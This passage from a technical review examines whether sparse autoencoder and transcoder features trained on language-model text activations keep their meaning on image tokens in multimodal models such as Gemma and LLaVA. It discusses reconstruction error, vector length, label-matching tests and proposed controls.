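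The poor fit may still hurt performance. Gemma-2-9B, which is close to LLaMA in size, scored 44.9% to 49.6%, and LLaMA's scores rose when Kravets and colleagues added the VISTA constraint. Poor reconstruction could be a sign that the projector doesn't convert images into tokens for the language model as well as it could. But a mediocre projector's tokens need not lie entirely outside the language model's feature space.

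### Image tokens can be very long vectors

Error might also be high because image vectors are much longer than text vectors. The mean squared error in both studies is unnormalised, so vector length affects it directly. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured vector lengths in nine models they built by joining three frozen language models to three frozen vision encoders. Image vectors were longer than text vectors in all nine, often 10 to 100 times as long. At those ratios, if a dictionary's error were the same fraction of vector length for both, its squared error would be 100 to 10,000 times as large on image tokens.

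Image vector lengths also differed greatly between language models. They stayed below about 1,000 in the models built on OLMo-7B, but the longest exceeded 100,000 in some of those built on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The extra length was spread fairly evenly over all the dimensions, not concentrated in a few. DINOv2 produced the longest vectors with every language model.

Averaging over positions makes this worse. Suppose one image token out of 256 has a vector a hundred times as long as each of the others, and the dictionary fails to reconstruct the same fraction of each vector. That one token contributes about 97.5% of the total squared error, so the curve barely reflects how well the dictionary reconstructs the other 255.

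Longer vectors can also activate more features. Suppose a feature fires when its encoder output exceeds 1, and a text vector gives it 0.5, so it stays off. A vector in the same direction but ten times as long gives it about 5, and the feature fires. Across a dictionary of thousands of features, many irrelevant ones that overlap only slightly with the vector would fire, and their directions would add up to a poor approximation. A long vector pointing in an ordinary direction could therefore produce both high error and high density, so the two measures are not fully independent.

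The language model is much less sensitive to a vector's length than the dictionary is. Each attention and MLP block in Gemma 2 and LLaMA first rescales its input to a standard size, so its computation depends on the vector's direction. Gemma Scope works on the residual stream before this rescaling, so its dictionaries can fail to reconstruct a vector that the next block can process normally.

Length might account for part of the convergence in Gemma. Lieberum and colleagues note that activation lengths vary by orders of magnitude between the model's layers and sites. If image tokens enter as long vectors and text vectors grow with depth, their lengths would become similar, and the error curves would move closer together even if the vectors' directions stayed as different as before. Krojer and colleagues did not measure Gemma, so this is only a possibility, and it would not explain why the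 matching rate also rises. Rescaling each image token to the usual length of a text token at that layer before applying the dictionary could test this explanation, but Venhoff and colleagues report no such test.

The same doubt applies to VISTA's success. VISTA's training penalty is the unnormalised squared error, which a projector can reduce partly by shortening its output vectors.

### Image tokens may contain more at once

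Density could also be high because an image token carries more information than a word, as dictionaries for vision encoders suggest. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that dictionaries for CLIP-B/32, a smaller relative of the encoder in the running example, need about 500 or more active features per image patch for a good reconstruction. Comparable dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, use 12 to 74 per token.

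In their tables, dictionaries for patches had between 750 and 1,010 active features at most layers and explained 99% of the variance. At one layer, a stronger sparsity penalty reduced the count to 89, and explained variance fell to 72%. A text-trained dictionary that typically uses a few dozen features might lose a similar amount of explained variance on image tokens, even if all its directions suited them.

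A linear projector can't easily reduce the number of active components in an image token. It turns a sum of 500 directions into a sum of 500 other directions, unless some cancel or fall on the same line. So image tokens may reach the language model with far more active components than a word usually has.

Joseph and colleagues offer several explanations for the high feature counts. Images may be denser in information than language. CLIP-B/32 also divides a picture into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch holds a larger share of the input. If the 500 features per patch were spread over 1,024 tokens instead of 50, the count would drop to about 25 per token, well within the range for language. The count also depends on the type of token, since CLIP's whole-image vector behaves differently from its patch vectors. Finally, the training methods come from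 work on language and may not find the sparsest description of an image.

Results from models that process both images and text give some support to the last of these explanations. Naghashyar and colleagues needed only 50 features per image token after retraining. Rajaram and colleagues used dictionaries trained on both images and text to approximate all the image tokens in their model. When they replaced the tokens with these approximations, the model's accuracy on questions about images dropped only slightly. Richness probably makes text-trained descriptions denser, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the misfit.

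### The choice of training text matters too

Dictionaries fit unfamiliar material less well even when it is text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with dictionaries trained on text from a single specialised domain. At the same number of active features, the specialised dictionaries explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance. The general dictionary's limited set of directions covered other things, so its worse fit does not imply that Gemma represents the domain outside the feature space of language.

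Dictionary size has a similar effect on reconstruction. The VISTA experiments used some of the narrowest Gemma dictionaries in a suite whose widest have about a million features. A wider dictionary has room for rarer directions, some of which image tokens may use. Comparing widths on the same photographs would show how much of the gap between image and text reconstruction is due to size. If a dictionary with a million features still did much worse on images than on text, missing rare concepts would be a less convincing explanation.

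Gemma Scope 2 would allow similar tests on Gemma 3. It covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

### Reading image tokens through text in context

Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens to read image tokens without a dictionary. They ran about three million short captions through a language model and stored the vectors of their words at eight layers. The model processes each word in the context of its caption, so the stored vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" also reflects the tower. For each image token, they found the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, which compares only the vectors' directions. They then gave GPT-5 the image with the relevant patch marked, along with the words for those five vectors. They counted a token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged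 that at least one of the words described something in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image.

With LatentLens, an average of 68% of image tokens were interpretable across 15 multimodal models and all the layers tested. Comparing the tokens with the model's input vocabulary gave 32%, and decoding them with its output vocabulary gave 24%. In the nine models with frozen language models, the LatentLens figure was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer, including the first.

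The contrast with VISTA is greatest for LLaMA. Kravets and colleagues found that image tokens from DINOv2 never came to resemble text in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Krojer and colleagues joined DINOv2 to LLaMA3-8B, a close relative, and found 77.4% of image tokens interpretable. The experiments differ in other ways, including the projector (linear in one, a small three-layer network in the other). But LatentLens is unaffected by vector length, and Krojer and colleagues found very long image vectors in LLaMA, so length is a good candidate explanation for the different results.

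LatentLens is a lenient test, though. A token passes if the judge finds just one of five words suitable, even if that word describes a different part of the picture. About 12% of tokens passed when a projector had barely started training, which is a rough estimate of the score expected by chance. The judge agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of cases. The test's leniency and the judge's errors could not raise a chance result to 68%, but "interpretable" here means only that the token is weakly related to something relevant.

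At layer 16, in some of the models built on LLaMA3 and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between an image token and its nearest text vector clustered around two values, one between 0.15 and 0.2 and the other between 0.35 and 0.4. Even at a similarity of 0.4, the text vector's direction accounts for only 16% (0.4²) of the image token's squared length. A combination of several text directions could account for more, but LatentLens could still find the right word for an image token when a dictionary can't reconstruct most of the token's vector.

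### The wrong layer's dictionary

Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens in the early layers most resembled text vectors from later layers, which they call the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo-7B and the SigLIP vision encoder, for example, most of the nearest neighbours of image tokens at the input came from layer 8. This is probably because a word's vector contains no context when it enters the model and gains it over several layers, whereas the vision encoder has already combined information from the whole picture.

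The image tokens then changed little. In the models with frozen language models, their similarity to their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

Each Gemma Scope dictionary is trained on text at a single layer, so an image token at layer 1 might resemble text at layer 8 and still fit the layer 1 dictionary badly. In that case, image and text vectors would converge in later layers mainly because the text vectors had changed, while the image tokens had changed little. Applying dictionaries from later layers to early image tokens would test this directly.

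Layer mismatch fits the timing only partly. Most of the neighbours came from layers 8 to 16, a quarter to half of the way through a 32-layer model, whereas Venhoff and colleagues saw convergence about 70% of the way through Gemma. In the LLaMA3 models, image tokens stayed closest to text from one particular layer throughout. If layer mismatch were the whole explanation, LLaMA's error curve should dip towards the text curve at about that layer, but Kravets and colleagues report no convergence at any depth. Length or the dictionaries themselves seem more likely to explain the LLaMA result.

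In LatentLens, three of the ready-made models showed large drops in interpretability at some layers. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. They standardised every dimension separately for image and text vectors, which removed the constant differences between the two, and interpretability then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers. If real image tokens share a constant component, like the 2 in the toy photographs, it could increase the dictionary's error without any loss of information about what a picture shows.

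### Images made to match words

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) challenge the late-convergence result more directly in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They call reconstruction error a proxy and test individual concepts instead. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average vector for a hundred other words. Starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the image's vectors at that layer pointed in the same direction as the resulting vector. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in making the image, what the image showed.

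When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons and half of the activities at layer 1. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. GPT-5 failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at almost every layer. At layers 15 and 20, recognition collapsed for nearly every category, the opposite of what late convergence would suggest. InternVL 3 8B, tested only on animals, showed no such collapse.

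An image optimised to match a word shows that some picture can match it, but ordinary photographs might not. Wybitul and colleagues partly address this with 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, the vector for each fruit's name was more similar to photographs of that fruit than to those of the other. In the middle layers, both names' vectors were more similar to random noise than to either set of photographs.

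These results contradict the claim that early layers contain no shared directions for images and text, at least in Gemma 3, but they don't contradict the error curves. Wybitul and colleagues subtract what images have in common before comparing directions, and they look for one concept at a time, while a dictionary has to reconstruct the whole vector. Gemma 3 could also learn to align image and text representations during pretraining, while Gemma-2-2b-it was frozen, so only its projector could adapt.

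High reconstruction error therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Venhoff and colleagues draw. It shows that a particular dictionary, at a particular layer and with thresholds set on text, leaves out much of the image vector, but not that the image's content lies outside the directions the model uses for language. For anyone using the dictionary to inspect Gemma 2 at layer 5, the list of active features for a photograph is still a partial and possibly cluttered description, even if the content is present in directions that another method could read.

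## Whether features keep their text meaning on images

The active features of text-trained dictionaries predict the kind of photograph well, but this is weak evidence that the features keep their text meaning. A dictionary that leaves out much of an image vector may still activate reliably different features for different kinds of photograph. The direct evidence about meaning consists of some good matches, some bad ones and a score that is easy to pass.

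### Sorting photographs by their features

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested prediction in *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, a work in progress posted online. They used a small LLaVA-style model that Intel built on Google's first Gemma-2B. Their dictionaries were trained on Gemma-2B itself and had 16,384 features per layer. The photographs came from CIFAR-100, whose hundred categories include dolphins, skyscrapers, boys and clouds.

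An image enters this model as 576 tokens, and the dictionary gives a separate list of activations for each one. A classifier needs a single list per image, so Chen and colleagues pooled them. The simplest way is to add up each feature's activations over all the positions:

F = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x₅₇₆)

They also tried keeping only the strongest few activations at each position and recording only whether each feature had fired. A linear classifier then learned a weight for each pair of feature and category, and assigned each image to the category with the highest weighted sum.

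They scored the classifier with macro F1. For one category, F1 combines precision (the share of images assigned to the category that belong there) with recall (the share of the category's images that the classifier finds). Macro F1 averages these scores over all categories. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among a hundred categories scores about 0.01.

| Baseline | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
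| Linear classifier on the single token that marks the end of the image | 0.48 |
| ResNet, a standard image-recognition network | 0.75 |
| LLaVA's own vision encoder | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues report that the dictionary features recovered nearly all of the vision encoder's performance. They list 0.83 "from LLaVa" beside these baselines, but don't make clear whether this is the features' own score. Features from layer 10 did best, ahead of layers 6 and 17. Adding up all activations, or keeping the top 50, worked better than keeping ten or fewer. Recording only whether a feature fired worked better than recording how strongly it fired. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, features from layer 6 had reached 0.49 in a run that had not yet finished.

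The comparison with 0.48 favors the dictionary, because that baseline uses one position and the features come from 576. A fairer baseline would pool the raw activations of layer 10 in the same way, which would show how much of the layer's information the features keep. Chen and colleagues don't report this baseline.

The same group extended the test to PaliGemma 2, a Google model built on Gemma 2, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used features from Gemma Scope dictionaries to classify images from CIFAR-100 and images of 102 types of flower and 20 Indian dishes. The best method overall was again to add up each feature's activations and record a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise. The appendix presents the image scores only as a chart, and Gallifant and colleagues call this part preliminary. They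 also fed the dictionaries activations from image–text pairs, so some of the signal may come from text positions. The follow-up makes it less likely that the first result was specific to one model, but it doesn't settle how close the features come to matching a vision encoder.

### The classifier never sees a label

A classifier's success can't show that any feature's label is right, as the earlier example of the "invoices" feature and the sunflowers illustrated. It also can't show that the features are the same ones that matter for text, because many different sets of features can support the same prediction. Gallifant and colleagues studied toxic comments in five languages and found the 20 features most useful to a classifier in each. The overlap between the English list and another language's list was often between 0.06 and 0.26, or about two to eight shared features. Yet a classifier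 trained on English comments still scored 0.888 on Russian ones.

Features with random directions might support it too. In the toy example from the earlier sections, the photograph of a dog on a lawn is (1, 0.6, 2) and the photograph of an empty lawn is (0, 0.6, 2). An arbitrary feature could multiply the three numbers by 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, add the results and fire when the sum exceeds 1. The sum is 1.12 for the dog photograph and 0.62 for the empty lawn, so the feature predicts the dog in these photographs. But it does not fire on the sentence about a dog on a lawn, (2, 1, 0), because the sum is only 0.7.

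With 16,384 such features, some will separate almost any two groups of vectors that differ. A random-dictionary control would measure this effect. Researchers would replace the encoder's weights with random numbers, set the thresholds so that the usual number of features fire, and train the classifier again. If the random version also scored about 0.8, the information would already be in layer 10 and the text training would have added little. A score of 0.4 would mean that the directions learned from text contributed substantially to the original score. Neither image study reports such a control.

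On text, a dictionary with random encoder weights scored uncomfortably close to a fully trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B while holding some parts at random values. They then tested how well the single most useful feature could classify a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. With 225 features active per token, a fully trained dictionary scored 0.70 and one with random, frozen encoder weights scored 0.65, while guessing would have scored 0.50. The frozen-encoder version is the closest to the control that the image studies need, because their classifiers use only the encoder's output. It isn't entirely random, since training still adjusted the thresholds and the decoder.

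*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse dictionaries, includes a more extreme case. Linear classifiers reading the activations of a small language model, Pythia-1B, were 94% accurate, and they were still 84% accurate when the model's weights were random. Even an untrained model evidently preserves enough of its input for a classifier to use. But when the classifier could use only a few features, dictionaries trained on the real model did much better than those trained on the random one.

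A demanding test can clearly separate trained features from random ones. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the DINOv2 image encoder. They looked for features that fired on all the ImageNet categories under a broader heading, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on no others. Among 491,520 trained features, 479 covered more than 99% of the categories under their heading, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions. Unlike in the classification tests, a feature here is penalized for the categories it misses, and no classifier can compensate by combining it with thousands of others.

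A random encoder would probably do far better than chance on CIFAR-100, though nobody knows whether it would come close to the vision encoder's accuracy. Until someone tests a random encoder, the classification result is better evidence about layer 10 of the model than about the dictionary.

### From cooking recipes to marine animals

Chen and colleagues also looked at the labels. For several categories they listed the two features that appeared for the most images out of a hundred. The dolphin lists change a great deal with depth:

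| Layer | Most common feature | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | International topics (26) |
| 6 | The book title *The Blue Zones* (25) | Water-related activities in a community (17) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Immersion, dipping or submerging in water (61) |
| 12 | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) | The ocean (53) |

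At layer 0, the labels don't indicate what an image shows. For example, a feature labelled "sports teams and community organisations" is among the top two features for images of skyscrapers, boys and clouds.

The image tokens may still contain information about dolphins at that point. Consistent with the earlier evidence of a mismatch between layers, *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that at the input to a multimodal model, a word's nearest neighbours were mostly variants of its spelling or form, while image tokens were already organised by content. A dictionary trained on text at layer 0 therefore learns features for word forms, and its labels describe those forms. It may have no feature that suits a vector already representing an animal in water, and whichever features happen to overlap with that vector will fire.

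The layer 10 result is unlikely to be a coincidence and is good evidence that some meaning transfers from text to images. A feature labeled entirely from text about underwater animals appeared for 88 of 100 dolphin photographs, and nobody had selected the photographs to suit it. The next feature on the list has a related label.

However, 88 out of 100 measures recall, and to keep its meaning the feature must also stay off on images with nothing marine in them. Chen and colleagues used 100 categories of 100 images each and removed every feature with more than 1,000 occurrences. If an occurrence means one image, the marine feature could have appeared for as many as 912 images besides the 88 dolphins, so its precision for dolphins could be anywhere from 8.8% to 100%.

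Some of those other images should activate it, since CIFAR-100 also contains sharks, rays and whales. A correct feature for sea creatures might activate on many hundreds of images, and a correct feature for animals in general would exceed the limit and disappear from the lists. It would be more useful to know how often the feature activates in each of the hundred categories. High rates for sharks and whales and low rates for tractors and roses would be strong evidence that it keeps its meaning.

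The other lists, which cover four categories including both strong and weak performers, are more mixed. From layer 10 onwards they contain 24 entries, counting two separate dictionaries at layer 12. By a rough and rather generous count, about five of these have no sensible connection to the picture. For example, features for skin ageing appeared for 59 of the cloud images, and features for character names and storytelling appeared for 62 of the skyscraper images. At layer 0, seven of the eight entries have no sensible connection.

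Several of the remaining entries are hard to call right or wrong, partly because a category name doesn't describe everything in a photograph. Photographs of boys activated features for clothing (89) and parental guidance (60). Clothing is visible in most photographs of boys, so that feature may be accurate. Parental guidance isn't visible, though text about boys often mentions it. A feature labelled "references to the sun" appeared for 57 photographs of skyscrapers and 47 of clouds, possibly because both kinds of photograph contain a lot of bright sky.

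### The cloud that was a data centre

At layer 12, a feature labelled "Terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure" appeared for 89 of 100 photographs of clouds in the sky. Only one feature appeared for more of them, 92, and its label was "Themes related to divine creation and celestial glory".

If the label is a complete description of the feature, the model is treating the sky as a data centre, which is hard to believe. There are better explanations. The feature might respond to the word "cloud" in any sense, with a label that is too narrow because the strongest passages happened to concern computing. It might represent clouds as such, and fire on computing only because the word is the same. Or it might respond to computing in text and to something unrelated in images, such as large pale areas without much detail. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

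| What the feature responds to | "A cloud hid the sun" | "Grey skies and drizzle" | "Our files are in the cloud" | Photograph of clouds | Photograph of a snowfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "cloud" | Fires | Off | Fires | Fires | Off |
| Clouds in the sky | Fires | Fires | Off, or weak | Fires | Off |
| Cloud computing only | Off | Off | Fires | Off | Off |
| Computing in text, pale areas in images | Off | Off | Fires | Fires | Fires |

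The photographs rule out "cloud computing only". The label is evidence against "clouds in the sky", because it was based on the passages on which the feature fired most strongly, and those were evidently about computing. The remaining explanations are that the feature responds to the word "cloud" or to pale areas in the images.

The feature seems more likely to represent the word "cloud". Chen and colleagues also tried a dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma at the same layer. Its most common feature for the cloud photographs, at 80 out of 100, had the label "The word 'cloud' in various contexts". The two dictionaries learned their features separately, so this is only suggestive. LLaVA's training could plausibly explain the link to the word. The model learns from captions and answers, so it has to produce the word "cloud" from pictures of clouds, which could move its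 representations of those pictures towards whatever directions it uses for the word.

If so, the feature carries information from the image to the right word, and calling this a failure of transfer would be misleading. But the feature's meaning is broader than its label, so anyone who relied on the label would wrongly report that a photograph of the sky activated a feature for servers.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of confusion on text, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences for half of the pairs and different meanings for the other half, as with astronauts in "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. The test checks whether the same feature is the strongest for the word in both sentences. In GPT-2 Small,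 dictionaries at deeper layers were better at giving different meanings different features. This separation is gradual, so it is normal to find a feature for a word in all its senses partway through a model.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that dictionaries using JumpReLU or TopK, newer activation functions designed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, did worse on this test than those using plain ReLU. A dictionary with lower reconstruction error won't necessarily separate the two meanings of "cloud".

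### The matching rate

Lists for a few categories can't tell us how often labels fit in general. Venhoff and colleagues devised the matching rate to answer that, using the frozen Gemma model from the earlier sections. For each image and each layer, they

1. applied the layer's dictionary at all 256 image positions;
2. dropped every feature that fired on more than 5% of their images, or on more than 0.5% of the text originally used to write the labels;
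3. took the three features with the strongest activations anywhere in the image;
4. gave GPT-4o the image and the three labels, and asked whether any label strongly matched a concept in the image.

The matching rate, M, is the share of images for which the answer was yes. Venhoff and colleagues used 1,000 images and ran the same procedure on the text-only versions for comparison. The image rate rose towards the text rate at about the depth where the reconstruction curves converged.

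The frequency filters stop features that fire on many kinds of images from always taking all three places. Kravets and colleagues define their matching rate without these filters and use Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the judge, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Venhoff and colleagues.

But the 5% filter would remove even a perfectly accurate feature for people, because people appear in far more than 5% of everyday photographs. If a feature counts as firing on an image whenever it fires at any of the 256 positions, then a feature that fires at random on one position in 5,000 fires on about 5% of images. Image tokens activate many more features in the early layers than in the later ones, so the filter probably removes more of the early layers' features, possibly including some of the best.

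### Why the score is easy to pass

A photograph counts as a success if at least one of its three labels fits. If the photograph of the sleeping dog produces "dogs", "tax law" and "baseball statistics", it counts as much as if it produces "dogs", "sofas" and "sleep". Labels can also fit by chance. If each label has a probability p of fitting an unrelated photograph, the chance that at least one of three fits is 1 − (1 − p)³. For p = 0.2, which is plausible for labels as broad as "outdoor activities" or "descriptions of clothing", that chance is 49%.

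Chance matches could also produce part of the rise with depth. Features in early layers often concern word forms, and no photograph can match a label such as "words ending in -ing". Features in later layers have labels about things and situations, which fit many photographs, so the rate might climb simply because the labels become easier to match. The text-only comparison helps by showing how high the rate gets at each layer when the model has the information in words, but it doesn't show how high the rate would be if the labels had nothing to do with the image.

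Kravets and colleagues found the low rate at every layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B with ordinary projectors, which suggests that luck alone doesn't explain the high later-layer scores elsewhere. A judge that accepted almost any three labels would have given LLaMA a high score in the later layers too. But the LLaMA dictionaries have different labels, so the chance of a lucky match could be different for them.

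The matching rate also reflects only a small fraction of the dictionary's output. If 80 features fire at each of 256 positions, there are over 20,000 activations, but the judge is given only three features. Those three may come from very few positions. Kravets and colleagues found that, across all the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the strongest activations for an image came from an average of about 5 different positions with the CLIP encoder, 8 with I-JEPA and 9 with DINOv2. Image tokens with unusually long vectors would tend to produce the strongest activations whatever they contain. The matching rate could therefore be high even if the labels were poor at the other 250 or so positions.

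Kravets and colleagues made one part of the test stricter by checking location. They took 380 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around objects, and kept the features whose labels named an object in the picture. They then checked whether each feature activated most strongly inside that object's box. In models trained with their VISTA constraint on Gemma-2-2B, features did so 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA and 20.1% with CLIP. The CLIP figure may be no better than chance, since a random position would fall inside a box that fills a fifth of the picture 20% of the time.

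This matters because the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP. Their matches can still be correct, since a patch of sofa can carry information about the dog. But a match is evidence only that there is a dog somewhere in the picture, not that the feature describes the part of the image where it fires.

Venhoff and colleagues report no comparison between the verdicts of their judge, GPT-4o, and human ones. Krojer and colleagues checked GPT-5 in a similar role on 1,020 cases, and its agreement with people was a respectable 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, they had given the judge single words, because whole sentences distracted it and made its answers inconsistent. Dictionary labels fall between single words and sentences. They are phrases such as "Terms related to aerial activities and operations", and their vagueness leaves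 the judge more room to find a connection.

### Controls that would make the test strict

The cheapest improvement is to shuffle the images. Researchers would give the judge the three labels from one photograph together with a different photograph, and call the resulting rate S. The corrected score is

(M − S) / (1 − S)

which is 0 when the real labels do no better than borrowed ones and 1 when every image gets a match. If M were 0.60 and S were 0.35, the corrected score would be 0.38. Computing S at every layer would also show whether later labels are simply easier to match. It would take 26,000 more requests to the judge for a 26-layer model and 1,000 images, a small cost beside training the model. A harder version would swap only similar scenes, such as one kitchen for another, and so test whether the labels go beyond the general setting. Venhoff and colleagues describe no control of this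 kind.

Shuffling wouldn't catch the cloud feature, because the judge would reject "cloud computing" for most borrowed photographs but, if lenient, might accept it for the sky because the word is right. Researchers could test for this by adding labels with the wrong sense to the judge's list, such as "financial institutions" for a river bank or "computer mice" for a photograph of the animal. The share that the judge accepts would estimate how often a match depends on the word alone. To test the features themselves, researchers could add photographs of each sense to the sentence pairs of Minegishi and colleagues.

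Neither control tests whether a feature stays off when it should. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on text by giving a judge model a feature's label and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and asking it to identify those that did. Guessing scores 0.5, and a label that is too broad or too narrow lowers the score. The same procedure would work with photographs. Researchers would keep the label from text and choose features at random, so that failures counted as much as successes.

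Dictionaries with random parts also do well on this test. Korznikov and colleagues obtained an average of 0.88 when they held directions close to their random starting values, against 0.90 with full training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries trained on models with random weights often got label scores similar to those from real models. These results weaken the claim about meaning less than they may seem to, because if a nearly random direction fires on dolphins in both text and photographs, its label is accurate in both. However, a high score can't show that the model relies on that direction.

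The most direct test would compare the same feature on text and images. For the marine-animal feature, researchers would measure how often it fires on sentences about sea creatures, other sentences, photographs of sea creatures and other photographs. Image vectors can be much longer than text vectors, so one firing threshold may not suit both. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring how reliably the feature activates more strongly on photographs of sea creatures than on other photographs.

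Olson and colleagues came fairly close to such a comparison. They asked LLaVA 1.5 to define an object, such as a clock, and separately asked it to describe a picture of one without naming the object in the prompt. For nearly all the categories they examined, many of the same features were among the most active 1% both times. But they had trained the dictionary on LLaVA's activations while it captioned images, so it wasn't a text-trained dictionary. They also took the features for the picture from LLaVA's written response, so much of the overlap could come from the word "clock" if the response contained it. They call the finding qualitative and say it needs further validation.

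Venhoff and colleagues built a text-only counterpart for every image in their experiment, but they compared the two sets only through averages over all the examples. A better test, which wouldn't need a judge to read feature labels, could use the same activations to count how many features each image shares with its own text and how many it shares with another image's text. If the first number were clearly higher, features would be responding to the same content in both forms.

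Even a dictionary that passed all these tests would be limited to concepts it learned from text. Chen and colleagues noticed that the photographs of boys depended heavily on features for clothing and parental care, and wondered whether dictionaries for multimodal models should be trained on images and text together, as Rajaram and colleagues did for LLaVA-NeXT.

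## What dictionaries trained on images as well as text find

A joint dictionary, one trained on activations from both image and text positions, can indirectly show what a text-trained dictionary misses. If a joint dictionary learns features that fire only on images, a dictionary trained on text alone may have no equivalent. Joint dictionaries do learn such features, but how many depends heavily on the training method. In one model, the share of image-only features ranged from 18% to 58%, and some of these may be half of a concept that the dictionary split into two features.

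### Joint dictionaries for LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues trained their dictionaries on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a fine-tuned model that joins CLIP to the language model Vicuna 7B. They collected activations from the model on ShareGPT4V, a dataset of 1.2 million captioned images. Kissane and colleagues had already found that a dictionary's features depend strongly on its training data, so Rajaram's team balanced image and text tokens and shuffled them together. They trained five ReLU dictionaries, for layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, on 1.5 billion tokens. Each dictionary has about 32,000 features, and on average only five of them fire on a token.

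Expert raters then examined randomly chosen features. For each feature, they saw a set of images and a separate set of text passages on which it fired, both sorted by how strongly it fired. They described what each set had in common, or recorded that they could find no pattern, and only then judged whether the two descriptions matched. A feature counted as multimodal if the descriptions matched. This test is much stricter than the matching rate, because a feature must have a recognisable meaning on images and the same meaning on text.

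The share of dictionary features that were multimodal grew with depth. This is weak evidence by itself because the raters seem to have seen only about 25 features per layer. (The count is uncertain because the paper gives a total of 250, but 25 features and 50 neurons at each of five layers would make 375.) If 40% of a layer's features were multimodal, a sample of 25 could easily show anything from 20% to 60%. But the multimodal share also grew among the neurons that the raters examined. Neurons are part of the model, so dictionary training can't have produced that trend.

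Rajaram and colleagues also checked whether the dictionaries contained visual concepts as specific as the thousand ImageNet categories. For a pair of categories, they subtracted the average image activation of one from that of the other, which gives a direction from, say, hay to pizza. They then searched for a small set of dictionary features that added up to this direction. Fewer than 100 features approximated it well, whereas random directions needed many more. The dictionary therefore represents the difference between two kinds of object, but spreads it over dozens of features.

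The dictionary did much worse on images altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. These alterations usually changed the activations of hundreds of features, and the features that changed most had no visible connection to the new answer. So even a dictionary trained on images can fail to explain how an image altered this way affects the model.

### Putting the approximations back into the model

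Rajaram and colleagues also ran a splice test, in which they replaced a layer's activations with the dictionary's approximations and let the model finish its answer. They tested it on questions about images from MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. Replacing activations only at the image tokens did little harm. When they replaced activations at all token positions, accuracy fell to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

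They attribute the collapse to the training data. The dictionaries were trained mainly on captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks consist of complex multiple-choice questions. In support of this explanation, the model still predicted text fairly well on held-out captions after the same replacement, about as well as in comparable tests of dictionaries for text-only models. Five features per token may also be too few for exam questions, where one lost detail can change the answer.

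The collapse is an extreme case of the poor fit to unfamiliar text described earlier, since the dictionary was trained on plenty of text from the same model and still failed on text of another kind. A joint dictionary trained on captions therefore differs from a text-trained dictionary with images added. It may lack features for code, law or arithmetic, which captions seldom mention but a broad text corpus would cover.

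In the same paper, deleting all the image tokens after layer 12 had little effect on how coherent the model's descriptions were. If the model hardly uses image tokens at layers 16, 20 and 24, even a poor dictionary could pass the splice test there, so the good result on image tokens is informative mainly at layers 8 and 12. Running the same test on a text-trained dictionary would show how much training on images had helped, but Rajaram and colleagues don't report this comparison.

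### Transcoders for Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues give a more detailed picture of what image features do, though they don't count them. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B on 360,000 examples:

| Source | Content of one example | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 text corpus | 2,048 tokens of plain text | 144,000 |
| ImageNet | One image and a caption | 144,000 |
| Cauldron, 50 visual question datasets | One image with questions and answers | 72,000 |

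Most examples contain an image, but each image takes only 256 tokens. Image tokens therefore make up about 16% of the mix, not counting the short texts that accompany the images.

Yang and colleagues also trained transcoders on text alone. The transcoders trained on both images and text explained more of the variance at every layer, with the largest gap in the middle of the network. The researchers suggest that visual features make the model's representations easier to explain. However, they tested each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how a text-trained transcoder performs on images.

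The lower score could also come from the formula, which divides the error by the variance, because mixing two kinds of data with different averages increases the variance. Suppose text and images each have a squared error of 1 and a variance of 4, so both score 0.25. If their averages are 4 apart and each supplies half of the data, the mixture has a variance of 8 and scores 0.125, even though the reconstructions are no better.

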